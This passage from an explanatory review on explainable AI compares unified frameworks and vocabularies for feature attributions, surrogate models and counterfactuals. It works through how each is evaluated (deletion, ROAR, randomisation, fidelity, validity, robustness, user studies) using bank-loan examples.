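Here E is the set of possible outputs, r is the reference or target (if there is one), and Z is the set of permitted inputs. E contains lists of numbers for an attribution, simple functions for a surrogate, and inputs for a counterfactual. The attribution fits the formula because KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values by minimising an error. The formula is correct, but it would fit most problems in which someone searches for the best of several options, so almost all the useful information is in the entries.

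A common form can also make different things look alike. For example, the reference and the target share a row because both are points of comparison, but they aren't interchangeable. Using a different reference changes the attribution, although the bank's decision stays the same. A different target, such as the score needed for a cheaper loan, means the applicant wants something else from the bank.

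The form also has no row for purpose, so it can't show whether the bank offers the £45,000 figure as a reason for its refusal or as advice. Adding the question and the intended reader, as Zhong does, would fix this. Zhong also limits the claim of unity, saying that the methods share a procedure but that their evidence and validity remain separate matters.

The objection is therefore a good reason to choose the rows carefully, but it doesn't count against common forms in general. Palacio and colleagues' comparison makes different SHAP lists look the same because it has no entry for the reference point. Fumagalli and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, records how an effect handles interactions, so it separates numbers that papers would otherwise give the same name.

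### Who uses these proposals?

Most clear examples of adoption involve people who worked on the original proposal. *Unifying VXAI* uses Palacio and colleagues' terminology throughout, but two of its authors, Adriano Lucieri and Andreas Dengel, also worked on the earlier paper. It also keeps some of the old ambiguity, since its term "explanation type" refers both to an algorithm's design and to the nature of its output. Herbinger and colleagues reuse Fumagalli and colleagues' four dimensions, and the two papers share three authors.

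There is better evidence that Covert and colleagues' framework has spread. Fumagalli and colleagues name it as one of their building blocks, and the two teams have no members in common. But they adopted the ideas under different terms, describing removal as the influence of the feature distribution and calling "model behaviour" an "explanation game". Herbinger and colleagues then went back to "behaviour" but replaced "removal" with "masking", adapting the notation of another paper.

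Official support for explainable AI hasn't settled the vocabulary. *Unifying VXAI* lists the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the EU's expert group on AI among the bodies that consider explainable AI a crucial part of trustworthy AI, but people can agree that explanations matter and still mean different things by "explanation".

Researchers in individual fields are still writing their own vocabularies. Innani and colleagues take their distinction between interpretability and explainability from Lipton and later surveys, and other terms from clinical ethics. Their case for a separate vocabulary is reasonable because they can define each term with examples that pathologists recognise, such as glands and dividing cells. But a regulator who reviews both a medical tool and a credit model has to learn two sets of definitions.

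Sarpong and Commey's checklist and Zhong's framework both date from 2026, so it is too early to judge their uptake. Sarpong and Commey present their checklist as a proposal, not a standard approved by the research community. Zhong tested the framework against two rival schemes on three hand-picked methods, but did all the classifying alone. Zhong recommends a better test, in which at least two other people independently apply the rules to unfamiliar methods. If they often assigned the same step to different roles, that would show that people use the framework's terms inconsistently, as they do the word "explanation".

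## How should each kind be evaluated?

Researchers test feature attributions by deleting features, surrogate models by running them on new inputs, and counterfactuals by running them through the black-box model.

### Tests for attributions

In a *deletion* test, the analyst replaces features with neutral values one at a time, in order from largest to smallest attribution, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should change a lot in the first few steps. An *insertion* test starts from a neutral input and restores the original values in the same order. *Unifying VXAI* points out that inserting the top features first produces the same inputs as deleting the bottom features first. Deleting from the top therefore tests whether the highlighted features matter, while inserting from the top tests whether they are enough on their own.

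The neutral values can decide which method wins. The second bank's formula was 3 × history + savings + 2 × income, and its applicant, with (1, 0, 2), scored 7. Ranked by their attributions against the customer with (1, 5, 1), the features come in the order savings, income, history. Ranked by slope, they come in the reverse order. The table shows the score after each deletion:

| Source of the neutral values | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by slope |
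|---|---|---|
| Customer with (1, 5, 1) | 12, 10, 10 | 7, 5, 10 |
| Customer with (3, 1, 2) | 8, 8, 14 | 13, 13, 14 |

With the first customer's values, the attribution ranking moves the score away from 7 by an average of 3.7, and the slope ranking moves it by 1.7. With the second customer's values, the averages are 3.0 and 6.3, so the slope ranking does better. Both rankings are correct, and the model is the same in both cases.

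Deletion can also make a correct attribution look useless. In the model that approves anyone with a job or a guarantor, an applicant with both has Shapley values of 1/2 for each, but deleting either feature alone changes nothing. Comparing the result with that of deleting features in a random order helps, because it shows that no ranking could have done better.

Some tests use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. *Infidelity*, which Sarpong and Commey describe as standard, is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output. To get the predicted change, the analyst multiplies each feature's number by the change in that feature and adds up the results. If the applicant's savings rise by £1,000, her score rises by 1. The slope of 1 predicts this exactly, while the attribution of −5 predicts a fall of 5, which gives a squared error of 36.

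In another version of the test, the analyst replaces features with reference values and adds up their attributions. Replacing her savings with the first customer's £5,000 raises her score by 5. The attribution of −5 accounts for this exactly, and this time the slope has the squared error of 36. An analyst could make either list look perfect by choosing the version of the test that favours it.

Deletion also creates unrealistic inputs, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the feature mattered. Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with this. The analyst deletes the top features from the whole data set, trains a new model on the rest, and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a great deal of computation. But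 ROAR tests the new model rather than the one being explained. If the bank's model uses salary and ignores tax, a correct attribution gives salary all the credit. After the analyst deletes salary, the new model can use tax instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test.

*Randomisation* tests, which Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed, check whether the attribution depends on the model. The analyst replaces the model's weights with random values, or retrains it on shuffled labels, and the attribution should change. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods that produce heat maps by working backwards through a network, failed the random-weights test. Passing proves little, because even a rule that gave every feature an equal share of the score would pass, since random weights change the score. KernelSHAP and LIME should also pass easily, since they depend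 only on the model's outputs, but Sarpong and Commey list no published results for either.

### Fidelity for surrogates

The main test for a surrogate is its fidelity. Suppose a bank's model refuses 90 of 100 applicants and approves 10, and two surrogates each match 95 of its decisions:

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals matched | 90 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Approvals matched | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
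| Overall fidelity | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the two match rates | 75% | 97% |
| Surrogate's approvals that are correct | 5 of 5 | 10 of 15 |

A rule that refused everyone would have a fidelity of 90%, so 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Surrogate A misses half of the approvals. Surrogate B finds them all, but the bank's model would refuse a third of the people B approves. *Unifying VXAI* cites Moradi and Samwald (2021), who calculate fidelity separately for each class, which would reveal this difference.

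Fidelity also depends on the test inputs, as the two straight lines for x³ show. On inputs very close to 1, the line with a slope of 3.03 has a typical error (root mean square) of 0.04, and the line with a slope of 6 has an error of 3.0. On the wider range, their errors are 6.5 and 4.9. Each line is better on the inputs it was fitted to, so a fidelity figure needs a description of the test inputs.

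A surrogate can have high fidelity without using the same features as the black-box model. To check for this, Messalas and colleagues (2019) calculate attributions for both models and count how many top features they share, while Amparore and colleagues (2021) compare the models' counterfactuals. Comparing attributions could expose a surrogate tree that splits on tax when the bank's model uses salary, but only with the right value function. Conditional Shapley values would hide the difference because they would give salary and tax equal credit in both models.

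### Five tests for counterfactuals

A counterfactual needs to be valid, close to the original, sparse and plausible, and to satisfy any constraints on what can change. Here are four candidates for the second bank's applicant, who needs a score of 10 and can't lengthen her credit history at will:

| Altered application | Valid? | Distance | Features changed | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
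| One more year of history | Yes (scores 10) | 1 | 1 | No |
| Income of £35,000 | Yes (scores 10) | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Income of £30,000 and savings of £1,000 | Yes (scores 10) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Income of £30,000 | No (scores 9) | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Analysts should first check validity, meaning whether the suggested change alters the model's decision, because a program could achieve a perfect distance score by returning every application unchanged. Among the valid candidates, the extra year is closest to the original application but breaks the constraint. If a researcher reported only average distance, a method would look better for suggesting the extra year.

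Plausibility is the hardest of the five to measure. One approach is to check whether the altered input is close to real cases or whether an outlier detector flags it. Another, by Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild typical examples. If an autoencoder trained on approved applicants rebuilds the altered application better than one trained on refused applicants, the altered application looks typical of approved applicants. But Hvilshøj and colleagues (2021) showed that autoencoders can be sensitive to small changes in the input.

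Hvilshøj and colleagues also proposed checking whether the altered input changes the decision of a second model trained on the same data. This check might catch a counterfactual that exploits a flaw in the first model. However, an applicant to one bank needs only that bank's model to approve her.

*Unifying VXAI* also warns of circularity, because many methods minimize distance and researchers then use distance to evaluate the results. These scores can show which method minimizes distance best, but not that the distance measures anything an applicant cares about.

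### Scores from different families

Validity is the share of a counterfactual method's altered inputs that get the desired decision, and fidelity is the share of the model's decisions that a surrogate reproduces. A counterfactual method with 100% validity therefore can't be ranked above a surrogate with 95% fidelity on those figures. Validity doesn't apply to a surrogate tree, because the tree isn't an altered input, and fidelity doesn't apply to a single altered input, because it doesn't predict anything.

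Analysts can convert one kind of output into another, but the explanation's evaluation score then also depends on the conversion. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe a common conversion, which gets a prediction from an attribution by keeping the top features, resetting the others to reference values and running the model. For the first bank's applicant, keeping only her income gives a model score of 0.50, just enough for approval. The bank refused her, so the prediction is wrong, even though the value attributed to income, −0.14, is exactly its Shapley value.

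*Unifying VXAI* collects automatic tests from 362 sources and sorts them into 41 groups. Only 15 groups could apply to all five of the review's explanation types, and 19 apply to just one. Twenty-five could apply to attributions, 21 to surrogates, and 25 to example explanations, the type that includes counterfactuals.

The 15 groups include tests of running time, size, agreement between repeated runs, and randomisation, but not deletion, surrogate fidelity or counterfactual validity. The review found no published use of any of the 15 on all five types, so even these are partly hypothetical. An analyst can compare LIME with a counterfactual search on speed, for example, but has no common score for how well each reflects the model.

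### One name for several measurements

The review also assigns each group of tests to one or more of seven criteria. Its list overlaps with the twelve properties in a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues and the four that Chen and colleagues compiled from earlier papers:

| Question | Nauta and colleagues | *Unifying VXAI* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation reflect the model? | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
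| Is it simple? | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony | Complexity |
| Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Continuity | Continuity | Robustness |
| Do repeated runs agree? | Consistency | Consistency | – |
| Does it fit what people expect? | Coherence, contrastivity | Plausibility | – |
| Is there an explanation for every input? | – | Coverage | – |
| Is the method fast and widely usable? | – | Efficiency | – |
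| Is it equally faithful for different groups of people? | – | – | Homogeneity |

Nauta and colleagues' other four properties are composition, confidence, context and controllability. *Unifying VXAI* leaves them out, mainly because they concern an explanation's presentation or a particular user's needs, which automatic tests can't easily measure.

Robustness, stability and continuity often mean the same thing, but other terms have several meanings. In the table, "consistency" means that a method gives the same result each time it explains the same prediction. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) use the word for agreement between explanations of different models trained on the same data. An exact Shapley calculation always meets the first definition but can easily fail the second, because the models may work differently.

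"Completeness" has at least three meanings. For attributions, it usually means that the attribution values add up to the difference between two outputs. Nauta and colleagues use it for how much of the model's reasoning an explanation covers. For Moshkovitz and colleagues, an explanation is complete if it covers enough for its intended use. In their example, a heat map correctly highlights a breast lesion that a radiologist has already found, but doesn't help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next. That heat map could be complete in the first sense but not in the third.

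Even tests of the same property can rank methods differently. Chen and colleagues compare two measures of robustness. *Max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a distance r:

max ‖E(x̃) − E(x)‖

where E(x) is the explanation of x and x̃ is a nearby input. *Local stability* divides each change by the distance moved before taking the maximum:

max ‖E(x̃) − E(x)‖ / ‖x̃ − x‖

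Suppose r is 1. One method's explanation jumps by 0.1 when the input moves by 0.001, then stays the same. Another method's explanation changes steadily by 0.5 per unit of input. The first method has better max-sensitivity (0.1 against 0.5) but far worse local stability (100 against 0.5). If a paper reports only "robustness", either method could rank higher, depending on which measure was used.

### When tests conflict

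Tomsett and colleagues (2020) compared popular tests of faithfulness for attributions. Sarpong and Commey report that the tests' scores in that comparison correlated only weakly, and that one test's highest-ranked method was often another's lowest. Some results also depended heavily on settings that the tests' creators hadn't documented. Han and colleagues' experiments two years later also found that the best method depended on the test.

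Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different tests and reporting any disagreement. This is better than reporting only the most flattering score, but averaging the scores wouldn't resolve the disagreement. In the savings example, one version of the test measured slopes and the other measured contributions, so an average of the two would measure neither.

An attribution method can be tested on a model that is known to rely on a particular feature. Bastings and colleagues, for example, add artificial shortcuts to text data, such as a word that reveals the correct label. They confirm that the trained model relies on the shortcut, then check whether the method ranks that word near the top. If it doesn't, the method has missed something important, which is strong evidence against using it to find similar shortcuts. But success with one conspicuous word doesn't show that the method would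 find a subtle combination of features.

A researcher can also know how the model works without knowing the right explanation. In the copied-feature example, the researcher has to choose between the interventional and conditional averages before marking any method's answer, and nothing in the model determines that choice. Surrogates have a similar problem, since several trees could imitate a model equally well. *Unifying VXAI* found no known-answer tests for surrogates. Such tests work better for counterfactuals. In a linear model, an analyst who has been given a distance and constraints can calculate the closest valid input and check whether a search finds it.

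Researchers often evaluate feature attributions by comparing them with people's judgements, such as which part of a photograph shows the animal. But if the model relies on the background, a faithful attribution will score badly. A method that always highlights the centre may score well, because photographers tend to put the animal there. These tests measure whether an explanation matches human expectations, which may be useful to know, but they don't measure whether it is faithful to the model.

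### Testing people on tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divide evaluations into three levels. *Application-grounded* tests have experts perform real tasks, *human-grounded* tests have ordinary people perform simplified ones, and *functionally grounded* tests, such as deletion and fidelity, involve no people. For example, a bank could give its loan officers explanations of real applications, ask volunteers to predict a simple model's decisions, or calculate a surrogate's fidelity.

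The main argument for involving people is that a faithful explanation can still be useless, such as a counterfactual that requires someone to change their age. Moshkovitz and colleagues want studies to measure whether people perform a task better, not whether they find an explanation satisfying. In John-Mathews's credit experiment, for example, Shapley values made people feel more able to act but did not significantly improve their answers.

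Studies with people can't replace automatic tests, because people can't tell whether an odd explanation is caused by the method or the model. Someone who saw "Posting" and "Host" in LIME's explanation of a religious post might reasonably have blamed LIME, although the classifier did use those words.

Studies with people are also slow and expensive. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct decisions from 60% to 70%. A study that asks each person for one decision needs about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level. Researchers can recruit 700 volunteers, but usually not 700 loan officers or cancer specialists. The results may also not apply to other tasks. Only 11% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed included a user study.

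One compromise is to test automatic measures against how well people perform with the explanations. A bank might find in one study that applicants follow advice more successfully when the counterfactual changes fewer features. It could then compare new methods for the same task by sparsity, the number of features changed, without repeating the study each time. This seems sensible as long as the bank checks the link again when the applicants or the advice change, because a method designed to minimise the number of changes could score well by suggesting a single change too large for anyone to make.

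### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues also propose a five-point checklist for papers on explainability. The examples in the last column are for a hypothetical paper on loan counterfactuals:

| Item | What to avoid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A circular or undefined goal | Find the closest application that the bank's model would approve |
| Falsifiable claims | Claims that rest on axioms, without evidence | Applicants who get the explanation choose more changes that work |
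| Faithfulness | Treating a picture as proof | Run every altered application through the model |
| Application | Vague claims such as "helps trust" | Help refused applicants decide what to do next |
| Evaluation in context | Using only synthetic measures | Test the explanations with refused applicants |

Proofs still have value despite the warning about axioms. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat proofs that a method has a stated property as one level of evaluation. A proof is enough to show that Shapley values add up to the difference between two outputs, but not that they help a loan officer make better decisions.

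They accept that perhaps no single paper will meet all five criteria, and they allow automatic tests to replace a user study if researchers have validated those tests for the task. Their checklist complements Sarpong and Commey's ten-item list, which mostly covers how a paper's attributions were calculated.

### From the question to the test

*Unifying VXAI* advises people to identify the type of explanation first and then the criteria that matter most for their purpose. It helps to start one step earlier, by writing down the question that the explanation should answer. The question determines the family, and the family determines which tests make sense:

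| The applicant's question | Family | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts account for the gap between my score and a typical one? | Attribution | Compare the numbers with an exact calculation, or with one that uses many more samples |
| What simple rule does the model follow for people like me? | Surrogate | Measure fidelity on new applicants like her, separately for approvals and refusals |
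| What would have got me the loan? | Counterfactual | Run the altered application through the model |
| What should I do now? | Counterfactual limited to feasible actions | Check validity after including the action's effects on other features |

The first test for an attribution is how accurately the program has calculated it, not deletion. The question already specifies most of what the numbers should be. Once the analyst has also chosen a value function and a rule for dividing the gap, there is one correct list, and only the accuracy of the calculation is uncertain. A deletion test that used different replacement values could reject the correct list. Deletion is more useful when the question is which features would change the output most if someone replaced them with particular values, and the test should then use those values.
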